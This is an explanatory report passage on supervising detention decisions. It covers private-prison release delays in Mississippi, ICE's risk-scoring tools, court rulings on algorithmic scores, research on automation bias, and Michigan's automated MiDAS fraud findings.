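Earlier research on reoffending is also inconclusive. One study in Oklahoma found that men from private prisons reoffended about 16% more often, while two in Florida found no difference. In all three, officials had chosen which prisoners went to which kind of prison, so the results could reflect differences between the prisoners rather than the prisons. The Israeli judges who struck down a private prison in 2009 did not need proof of extra abuse, but anyone who judges supervision by its results first has to account for how prisoners were assigned.

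### Ninety extra days in Mississippi

Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, studied 26,593 prison sentences of one to six years that men in Mississippi began between 1996 and 2004. About 19% of the men spent some time in a private prison. They were younger than the others and had longer sentences, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading.

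The state had begun using private prisons in 1996 and opened, expanded or closed several over the period. State policy was to fill private beds first because they were cheaper, and each new prison filled within two weeks. A man's chance of going to one therefore depended partly on how many private beds happened to open during his sentence, which had nothing to do with his character. Mukherjee used this in three steps:

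1. For each man, she counted the private beds that opened during his sentence, minus those that closed. She ignored changes in the first or last 90 days, when the state did not move people to private prisons.
2. She estimated how much that number changed his chance of private custody. Each additional 1,000 beds raised it by about 3.4 percentage points.
3. She compared time served using only the part of the difference in placement that the beds could predict, among men with similar offences, sentences, records, ages and counties of conviction.

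Private custody added about 90 days, or 4.8% of the sentence, with a wide 95% range of roughly 38 to 141 days. Two simpler methods gave similar answers. An ordinary comparison with the same controls gave 85 extra days, and matching each man in private prison with a similar man in a public one gave 71.

The method assumes that new beds affected release dates only by moving people into private prisons. If officials also became less willing to grant early release when new beds eased crowding, the study would wrongly attribute some of the resulting delay in release to private custody. Mukherjee thinks this is unlikely, and the agreement between the methods is reassuring, but nobody can prove the assumption.

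Her theoretical model explains why a company might hold people longer. The state usually paid a fixed daily amount, *P*, for each occupied bed, and an extra day cost the company a smaller amount, *C*. Delaying a release also takes effort, and Mukherjee assumes that this cost grows with the square of the delay, so that *d* extra days cost *Md*². The company then makes the most profit when

*d* = (*P* − *C*) / 2*M*

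Suppose the company makes $10 on each extra day and *M* is 0.05 (both figures are invented). The most profitable delay is then 100 days. If closer monitoring doubles *M*, the delay falls to 50 days. In this model, monitoring shortens the delay but never removes it, as long as an extra day earns the company something.

The model shows an incentive, but the data don't show that anyone acted on it deliberately. They do show a difference in conduct reports, the formal write-ups guards give for anything from disobeying an order to possessing banned items. Among men admitted from 2000, when these records begin, 46% of those in private prisons received at least one, against 18% in public prisons. After Mukherjee controlled for offence, sentence, age and other factors, the gap fell to between 9 and 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. This part of the evidence is weaker because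 most of the new beds had opened before 2000, so she could not use them to isolate the effect of private custody on reports.

The reports could also reflect real misbehaviour. Private prisons may have had harsher conditions that provoked more trouble, or guards who were better at spotting it, and public guards may have let more of it go unreported. In the American Economic Association interview *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), Mukherjee thought the most likely explanation was staff turnover. Private guards in Mississippi earned about $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for public guards, and she believes new guards write people up because they have not yet learned to keep order in other ways.

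Whatever the cause, the state controlled release. A parole board of five state employees had to agree unanimously before a man went home early, and it used the same process for private and public prisons. But the board gave weight to behaviour in prison, which it knew about largely from guards' reports. Its members had no obvious way to tell whether a man with many reports had misbehaved more often or had guards who reported more.

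The usual checks would probably have missed this because each report concerned a minor event, and most would have looked proper on paper, with a rule, a breach and a signature. No prisoner could have pointed to the decision that kept him in prison three months longer. The pattern appeared only when someone compared thousands of sentences, and by then the men had served the time. The state got no obvious benefit from the extra time, since Mukherjee found no clear effect on reoffending, though her estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. She calculates that the extra days used up about half the money private prisons were supposed to save.

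Mukherjee recommends that states appoint committees to check whether guards issue reports correctly. The state could also compare report rates between prisons every month. That would still be supervision after the fact, but the results could reach the parole board before most of the men came up for release.

The study covers one state's prisons about two decades ago, and public prisons also have a reason to keep their beds full, since their budgets often depend on prisoner numbers. Even so, it is the strongest evidence here that the operator matters, because it comes closest to comparing similar prisoners in public and private prisons.

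### When the state runs the rooms itself

Abuse also happens in custody that the government runs itself. In September 2026 a federal judge, Lewis Kaplan, issued a permanent injunction over the holding rooms that ICE ran in its own offices at 26 Federal Plaza in Manhattan. According to The New Republic's *Federal Judge Torches ICE for Mass Detention in "Degrading" Conditions*, ICE usually held fewer than ten people there at a time until the end of May 2025, when the number rose to between 40 and 70. Kaplan found that people stayed "far longer than 72 hours". One man described nine and a half days in a room with 70 others. Detainees slept on foil sheets laid over concrete with the lights on, had no way to wash, and had little access to lawyers. ICE said it offered three meals a day, but detainees described one or none.

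Kaplan also found that officials had tried to "sanitize the record after the fact", which a profit motive can't explain. At both Brook House and in Manhattan, the people whose conduct was in question wrote the records, so later supervision that starts from those records relies on their account. A court can take sworn evidence from detainees, and it can sometimes act quickly. Kaplan had first ordered ICE to relieve the crowding in August 2025, within days of the lawsuit but more than two months after the rooms filled up.

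DHS OIG's findings on inspections are also evidence more about supervision than about companies. Local governments were the contracting party at most of the facilities it examined, even where a company did the work, and the announced visits, unanswered lists and open-ended waivers affected all of them. A contract does let the government withhold money or hire someone else, a form of pressure it lacks over its own staff. ICE mostly did not use that pressure, whereas the Bureau of Prisons did at D. Ray James. But a company paid daily for each occupied bed has a reason to keep people in custody that a salaried civil servant doesn't have.

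The offices that oversee ICE have also lost capacity. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to lay off nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman, who investigated detainees' complaints in public and private facilities. Civil rights groups sued, and in May the department said it would keep the offices open with far fewer people. The cuts came just as ICE began to detain many more people, including those on the floor at Federal Plaza.

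## When an AI tool's output counts as the decision

Inspectors and complaints offices deal with people already in custody. The police officers, immigration officers and judges who decide whom to detain often have a score or a database match to consider. Governments usually describe these tools as advice. ICE, for example, used the Hurricane Score to rate immigrants under supervision in the community from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. According to Fortune (2024), a Homeland Security official named Hysen wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and only informs the people who do.

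This is hard to reconcile with how the Department of Homeland Security later classified the score. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 lists the score as "high-impact", OMB's label for tools whose output is a principal basis for a decision. ICE has since retired the score, but the disagreement applies to every tool of this kind. The state needs to check the officers if they make the decision, but if the score decides, checking the officers misses the people who designed the score.

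### When advice becomes the decision

A score, ranking or match counts as the decision when a different output would have changed the result for the same person, and the official's own examination of the case was unlikely to prevent that. This can be true no matter who signs the order, and even if a rule requires officials to weigh the output alongside other things, because they may weigh it and still follow it every time.

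The first half of the definition can be measured, at least in principle. Give some officials a file with the output "high risk" and others the identical file with the output "low risk". The tool's influence is

*I* = *P*(detain | high) − *P*(detain | low)

where each *P* is the share of officials who order detention. If *I* is 0, officials ignore the tool, and if it is 1, the output settles every case. Suppose 80% of officials detain the person when they see "high" and 30% when they see "low" (invented figures). Then *I* is 0.5, and the output alone changes the result about half the time.

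How often officials agree with a tool is much weaker evidence. Officials who agree 95% of the time may have read every file and reached the same view, or they may have read none. Only cases where the tool is wrong can distinguish the two groups. Researchers have run experiments on how people use scores, but a court usually has only the agency's records.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in agencies' written guidance, which an agency may call non-binding while its staff treat it as a rule. Judge Alvin Hellerstein cited several such cases in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020). In one of them, the FCC had used a schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. The appeals court looked at how the FCC used the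 schedule, not at what the FCC called it. The same approach suits risk scores, provided someone also asks why staff rarely depart from them.

### Choices made before anyone is arrested

The official in the risk-rating case spent a few minutes on the woman's file. Other people had already made choices that affected her more, perhaps years earlier.

They chose what the tool predicts. Software that predicts missed court dates treats someone who went to the wrong courthouse like someone who left the country. They chose the data, and decided that a matching name was enough to attach a court record to a person. They set the threshold at which a number becomes "high risk". They chose the default. If the form opens with "detain" already selected, detaining her takes one click, while releasing her may take a written reason. Finally, they chose what the official sees. A screen that listed each missed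 hearing beside a date of birth might have exposed the mistake in seconds, but this official saw only a rating.

Each of these choices is an exercise of discretion, made once and in advance for everyone the tool will score. Suppose a police force arrests 20,000 people a year and lowers the threshold from 7 to 6, which puts 1,500 more of them in the high-risk group. If officials respond to the rating as in the earlier example, the change adds 750 detentions a year (these figures are also invented). The people who approved the change may have done so in an hour-long meeting, without having met anyone who would be detained because of it.

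The guard in the isolation case, by contrast, decides about one man in front of him, and his next decision may go differently. The designers' choice is in some ways easier to supervise, because it is written down, stays fixed until somebody changes it, and can be examined before it affects anyone. But if nobody examines it, any mistake in it repeats, and each detainee sees only one instance, as with the conduct reports in Mississippi.

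Whether a vendor or an agency makes these choices affects their legitimacy, but it makes no difference to whether the threshold is right.

### The tool that could not recommend release

ICE made such choices itself in its Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that adds up points under fixed rules and is much simpler than most AI. For many of the immigrants it arrests, federal law lets ICE choose between detaining them and releasing them with or without a bond while an immigration court decides whether to deport them. ICE accepts that it must consider each person individually. Since 2013 its officers have used the tool when first deciding whether to detain or release someone. It scores the person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommends an outcome.

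The range of possible outcomes shrank over time, according to the detainees' complaint in *Velesaca* and an analysis of ICE's data by their expert:

| Period | What the tool could recommend |
| --- | --- |
| From 2013 | Release, release on bond, leave it to a supervisor, or detain |
| From about 2015 | Release, leave it to a supervisor, or detain |
| From June 2017 | Leave it to a supervisor, or detain |

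The points also changed, according to the New York Civil Liberties Foundation's *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), a brief for the detainees that reconstructs the change from ICE's scoring rules. Before June 2017, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 got 14 points, those who had entered earlier got none, and those with an unknown entry date got one. Afterwards all three groups apparently got 14, and a total of 10 meant high risk. A single answer about how someone had crossed the border, possibly decades before, could therefore make them high risk.

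In an email on 6 June 2017, ICE told its field offices that recommendations from the tool's new version would comply with the president's orders on immigration enforcement. A few people had changed settings that then applied to every later arrest, which is the purest form of the discretion described in the previous section.

The results in New York changed sharply. The detainees' expert compared people whom the tool itself rated as a low flight risk and a low danger:

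| ICE's decision on low-risk people | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The detainees argued that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied this. Its lawyers said that a supervisory officer made the final decision after using the tool, which left the matter "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". They also pointed out that the tool was passing more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein replied that neither point explained the steep rise in detention. ICE also mentioned how many of the people it arrested had criminal records, but did not claim that this had changed around 2017. Hellerstein found that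 the detainees were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered ICE to stop using any practice stricter than those it used before 6 June 2017.

The figures suggest that, on the definition above, the tool's score had little influence in New York, because people were going to be locked up whatever it was. The tool still rated 322 people as low risk, and officers detained 96% of them. Officers departed from the tool more often than before, but few of those departures can have been releases, since almost nobody went free. The real decision was the 2017 policy, and both the tool's new settings and the officers' signatures carried it out. The missing release option may still have mattered at the margin, since an officer who wanted to release someone had no recommendation to support the choice. The detainees' lawyers later asked the judge to make ICE restore the old version of the tool.

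Describing each detention as an officer's free choice also gave ICE a legal advantage. A federal statute bars courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary judgement about an individual detainee. Hellerstein could intervene only because the detainees challenged the policy behind the judgements.

Detainees could ask an immigration judge for release, and ICE argued that this was a sufficient remedy. Abraham Uzategui, one of the two men who brought the case, was arrested on 18 February 2020, first saw an immigration judge two weeks later, and then had until 9 April to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. According to the complaint, about 40% of people who got a full bond hearing won release. Hellerstein held that a later hearing "does nothing to mitigate the harm" of the weeks in detention before it.

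His order changed very little. An ICE manager testified that the New York office had added a worksheet for recording reasons but had not changed how it made decisions, and that nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. The two sides settled in March 2022, and ICE did not admit to the policy. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) required ICE to instruct its New York officers that release was always available even though the tool could not recommend it alone, and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker". ICE also had to send the detainees' lawyers regular data, including whether each officer and supervisor had agreed with the tool.

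Between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released 0.8% of the people it covered and set a bond for 0.4%, Newsday reported when Hellerstein found ICE in breach of the settlement in 2025. He ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for each day of further breach, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The data that ICE had to hand over made the breach easy to prove, but the ruling still took three years. Telling officers that a tool does not bind them evidently doesn't help much if they are bound by something else.

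ICE has since tried to remove the individual decision. In 2025 it began treating people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reported in September 2026 that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy and that the Supreme Court might soon have the final say. Like the 14 points, the policy makes unlawful entry decisive, but it is an open legal claim that judges can reject, whereas the points were in a scoring table that the detainees' lawyers obtained only through a lawsuit.

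### What the courts have asked

Courts elsewhere have had to rule more directly on how a score may be used. The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in it. The trial judge referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the tool's formula because the vendor kept its weights secret.

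Loomis lost. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider the score as long as it is not determinative. The judge must not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court relied partly on Loomis's ability to check the answers that fed into the score. It also required written warnings. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in *Today's General Counsel*, lists some of them: the method is secret, nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, and some studies question whether it rates black offenders as high risk disproportionately often. The court also noted that COMPAS compares a person with a similar group and does not predict what that individual will do.

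This test is weak because it mostly relies on the judge's word. Loomis's judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could prove otherwise. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a commentator named Slobogin doubts that judges can follow the ruling, because a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely whatever warnings come with it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to put their reasoning about the score on the record, which would help a little. In the risk-rating case, the official gave no reason except the rating, so the detention would fail under *Loomis*, though it might have passed if the official had added the words "seriousness of the offence".

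The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) was more willing to look beyond who formally made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a bank had refused a consumer a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The EU's general data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA said that it only produced a number and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

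Their main reason was that if the score were only preparation, the person could get no explanation from anyone. The agency would have made no decision to explain, and the bank, which did make one, does not know how the agency calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the passage on this "lacuna in legal protection". The woman in the risk-rating case faces the same gap between the vendor and the police official. Lawyers writing on Mondaq have asked what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the ruling does not give a percentage. The ruling also does not bind the police directly. A separate EU directive governs how they use personal data, with a similar ban on solely automated decisions. Courts seem likely to read the two bans alike, but the court did not decide that in SCHUFA.

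In February 2025 the same court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what such a person may find out. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that he was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to his data. A formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but it might be enough to tell him how far different data about him would have changed the result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the firm's. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the vendor did not have to disclose its method.

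An explanation of this sort, such as "Without the four missed court dates, your rating would have been low," would have shown the woman at once that the police had the wrong record. But it would have helped only if she had received it on the first day, and the directive on police data contains no equivalent right to learn a tool's logic.

Timing was central in an earlier CJEU case, *Ligue des droits humains*, summarised in the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). EU law requires airlines to hand over booking data, which special police units compare with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. According to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, a person must review each match individually by non-automated means. The judges insisted on this partly because of the error rate, citing European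 Commission figures showing that at least five out of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to have been flagged wrongly.

They also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls this passage ambiguous because it may still allow criteria that a model produced and a person approved. It is clear enough, though, that somebody has to choose the criteria and that the system may not rewrite them afterwards. This answers the worry about a vendor updating its model without asking, at least for passenger data.

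Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set limits at an even earlier stage, on the analysis itself. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their stored data. Hesse's police used a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. The court held that such analysis in itself interferes with people's rights, and that the interference grows more serious as the analysis covers more data and uses more complex methods. For the most intrusive kind, the police need an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. Neither law required that, so the court struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. The court added that self-learning systems need special safeguards, and that software from private companies brings a risk of unnoticed manipulation or access by outsiders.

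These courts therefore applied their checks at different stages. The Wisconsin justices examined the reasons a judge gives at the end, and in SCHUFA the CJEU examined how strongly others rely on the score. In *Ligue*, a person had to intervene between the match and any action. The German judges asked whether the police could run the analysis at all. The checks in *Ligue* and the German case would be most useful to a state that wanted to protect people from decisions it cannot undo.

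### Overridden tools, trusted matches and flagged files

Passenger matching is the clearest example of a tool that officials often override. If reviewers reject five matches in six, a match is rather poor advice and does not decide whether the police question or arrest someone. But a high override rate can mislead if all the overrides go the same way. If officials accept every recommendation to detain and reject half of the recommendations to release, they override the tool often, yet a recommendation to detain always decides the matter. Anyone applying the definition should therefore calculate influence separately for each output. In the New York figures, for example, officers departed from the tool more often while releasing almost nobody.

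Officials who never override a tool may still be making the decision themselves. Suppose a tool matches a person's fingerprints to a warrant, and the officer also checks the name, photograph and date on the warrant. The officer may never need to override the tool, but its match is evidence for the officer's decision. The match counts as the decision only if the officer would have gone ahead even if it had been wrong.

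The output of ICE's Mobile Fortify app, which was in use in 2026, seems to count as the decision. Agents use the app to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Tech Policy Press reports that ICE has described its results as a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, and that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid. An agent who treats a match as definitive has no reason to look at anything else. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, the department's January 2026 inventory listed the app as high-impact and in use since May 2025, but ICE had not finished assessing its impact and had no process for people to contest a result. OMB had told agencies to stop using high-impact tools by April if they lacked the required safeguards. The department updated its inventory in July, and an analyst quoted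 in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* asked what had happened in between.

The department decides for itself whether its tools count as decisive, and that judgement affects whether the required safeguards apply. In January it listed 51 active uses as high-impact. It listed another 46 in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but decided that they were not, usually because the tool only supported a decision. Those 46 are exempt from the required safeguards, including an appeal process. Just Security had already criticised the department for exempting tools because a human reviews the output, which OMB's current definition does not accept as a reason. In July, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously reported.

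One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department says that ELITE's outputs are limited to addresses and are not a principal basis for any decision. That may well be true of the arrest, if officers have separate grounds for it, but the address determines which home they go to. If it is wrong, they go to a stranger's home.

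Some tools only select files for closer examination. Lawfare describes software at US Citizenship and Immigration Services that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Suppose that officers find a serious inconsistency in 20% of the files they examine closely and in 5% of the others (invented figures). A flag then raises the chance that an officer finds one by 15 percentage points, even if every officer is careful and honest. The flag determines who is examined closely, but it is not the decision on the application, because an officer examines the file and can clear the applicant. For an asylum applicant, the extra examination means delay and worry. If a flag sends police to search someone's home, it comes close to deciding a coercive act.

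*Loomis* and SCHUFA would probably not cover a flag like this, since an official later reaches an independent view. The German approach would cover it, because it applies whenever the authorities run the analysis, regardless of how the result is used. Without such a rule, applicants have to find out about a flag before they can complain about it, and the agency does not tell them when the software has flagged them.

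## Whether human review catches an AI tool's errors

When people cannot see the flag or score that counts against them, usually only the official who reads it before acting can catch a mistake in it. If the official misses the mistake, the next chance comes when the person finds out what has happened and appeals. Researchers have studied how officials use flags and scores in courts and in laboratories. The best evidence on appeals comes from Michigan and Australia, where governments relied on software to demand repayment from people who had claimed benefits.

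### How judges use a score

Evidence from courts so far suggests that judges adopt risk scores less readily than many people expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research from 2010 to 2025 on risk scores in criminal courts. They concluded that the scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and saw little sign that judges relied on them too much.

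The most careful studies are two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. This points system uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation on whether to require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to be released.

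*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the trial's data on 1,891 first hearings. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision online, from a file that contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history the judge looks up. They hear from nobody, so they work much like the official in the risk-rating case.

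The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when the judge did not see it. The published counts give these shares:

| Place | What the PSA recommended | Judge required cash bail without seeing the PSA | Judge required cash bail after seeing the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County | Release without cash | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah | Release without cash | 80% | 72% |
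| Utah | No release without cash | 85% | 84% |

Seeing the recommendation changed the judges' decisions by less than ten percentage points in every row, so it was far from determining them. The PSA's recommendations were usually harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah.

Judges who often disagree with a tool are not necessarily good at spotting its mistakes. That is hard to test, because if a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round the problem by using the random assignment:

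1. Some people would stay out of trouble if the judge released them without cash. Because chance decided which cases came with the PSA, both groups should contain about the same share of such people.
2. The judge either releases each of them, and they visibly stay out of trouble, or needlessly requires cash, which nobody can see.
3. So if one group has three more people per hundred who went free and stayed out of trouble, it must have three fewer needless bail orders per hundred.
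4. Mistaken releases are visible, since those people miss court or get arrested again. Adding the change in mistaken releases to the change in needless bail orders gives the change in the judge's total errors.

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 76% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. The team also estimated that either the PSA or a large language model, used alone, would have made more mistakes than the judge. The PSA in particular would have required cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary.

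This evidence is fairly reassuring about automation bias, but it gives little support to the idea that a person and a tool will correct each other. Neither trial tested the kind of mistake made in the risk-rating case. The PSA printout lists the past events behind each rating, so a judge could see four missed court dates but not that they belonged to someone else. The woman would have known at once, but under a procedure like Utah's she would not have been there to say so.

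### When reviewers do rely on the machine

Automation bias is easier to find outside courtrooms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI's risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards its opinions, both in the text and in their own views. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

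Judges probably resist a tool's advice more than the annotators did because they have set bail many times and have firm views about it. Overriding the PSA also takes no more work than following it. The people doing the annotation task had less reason to trust their own judgement, and they had to do extra work to make each correction. Officials who confirm a face match or check a list of suspected overpayments seem closer to the annotators than to the judges. The court trials are also weak evidence about recent AI models, since the judges received no advice from one.

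Reviewers can also make a tool's output worse. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people predict what defendants would do, with or without an algorithm's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw the advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but the algorithm alone did better than either group. So on average the participants lost accuracy when they departed from the advice. The advice reduced mistaken predictions of crime for both black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another experiment, in which participants anchored on a risk score, were no more accurate, and in some conditions treated the races more unequally.

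Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied real sentences in Virginia, which gave judges a risk tool from 2003, mainly to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Judges often ignored its advice, and defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when they did. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias among judges. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the tool consistently would have shortened sentences, with slightly more reoffending.

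The tool's influence in Virginia also shrank over time. Stevenson had earlier found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. Evidence from a tool's first year may therefore not show how officials will use it later, and an agency that checks only once for over-reliance could miss a later increase or decrease.

### Whether a reviewer makes a bad tool acceptable

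Governments often allow a contested algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys these policies and argues that the evidence shows people cannot do the oversight the policies require. The condition also makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use, and it lets the vendor and the agency blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

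Part of the problem is that reviewers are short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review Google's automated account bans "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule. The official in the risk-rating case had twenty files to clear in one morning.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before using it. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

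The main counterargument is that some reviewers have information the tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override a pretrial algorithm, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected details the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. The better judges seemed to use these details well, as they were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict how someone will behave before trial.

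The Utah figures partly fit this reply. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release, judges who hadn't seen the PSA released some and required cash from others. Within two years, 9.8% of those released and 14.0% of those asked for cash had been rearrested. The judges may have noticed something about the second group, but losing a job while in jail could also make someone more likely to reoffend.

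Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to. The reply shows that human review can work when reviewers have relevant facts and know which ones matter. It does not show that a particular agency's reviewers do, and Green asks only that the agency prove this first. He seems right about how agencies use oversight to excuse a tool, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it exempted tools from safeguards because they only supported an official's decision. But it would be a mistake to conclude that an agency does better with no reviewer, which is roughly what Michigan tried.

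### How Michigan accused people of fraud

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, known as MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The fullest account is by a federal judge, David Lawson, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed rules, called logic trees, in this order:

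1. MiDAS compared what an employer reported with what a person had claimed. If they didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire, in many cases only through an online account.
2. The person had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If no reply arrived, MiDAS recorded that the person had deliberately misled the agency.
3. If a reply arrived, certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program had no means of telling a lie from a mistake.
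4. MiDAS made the finding, usually at night, and issued notices. These explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the person had lied.
5. The person owed the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and had 30 days to appeal.
6. If the person neither appealed nor paid, the agency took tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

The agency could take someone's tax refund, a coercive decision, without any official looking at the case and without the person knowing. Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and the agency wrote to her old address. Between 2014 and 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, while several of its letters came back undelivered. She later accepted that she had reported the wrong wages, but said it was a mistake.

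The agency's method could also create a discrepancy where none existed. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and when the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the total evenly across the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would give her a wage of $500 in every week. She would appear to have hidden earnings during the seven weeks she was out of work.

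The notice that MiDAS sent to Khadija Cole listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, and demanded $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy agreement, so she was not clearly innocent. But hardly any hourly worker earns the same amount to the cent every week for three months, and anyone who read the notice might have questioned the figures.

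The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. An early check of 22,427 of them found that 93% were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency then reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
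| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Some people whose cases were reversed had still owed money. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. They should have repaid the benefits without the penalty, which was usually much larger.

### What the staff and the vendors added

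The investigators' work may explain part of the difference between 85% and 44%. But the agency did not choose at random which cases to send them, so they may have received more cases of real fraud. Even with their involvement, nearly half of the findings did not hold up on review.

Agency staff had mostly been applying the same rules as the computer. Lawson found that when staff made a finding themselves, they used the agency's logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the questionnaire went unanswered. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaged wages. The investigators had followed a policy that the US Department of Labor later rejected, and a reviewer who follows a wrong rule will not catch the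 errors it causes.

In another 15%, the agency contacted the claimant during the review and learned something new. The logic trees couldn't give this kind of help, which took a reviewer little more than getting in touch.

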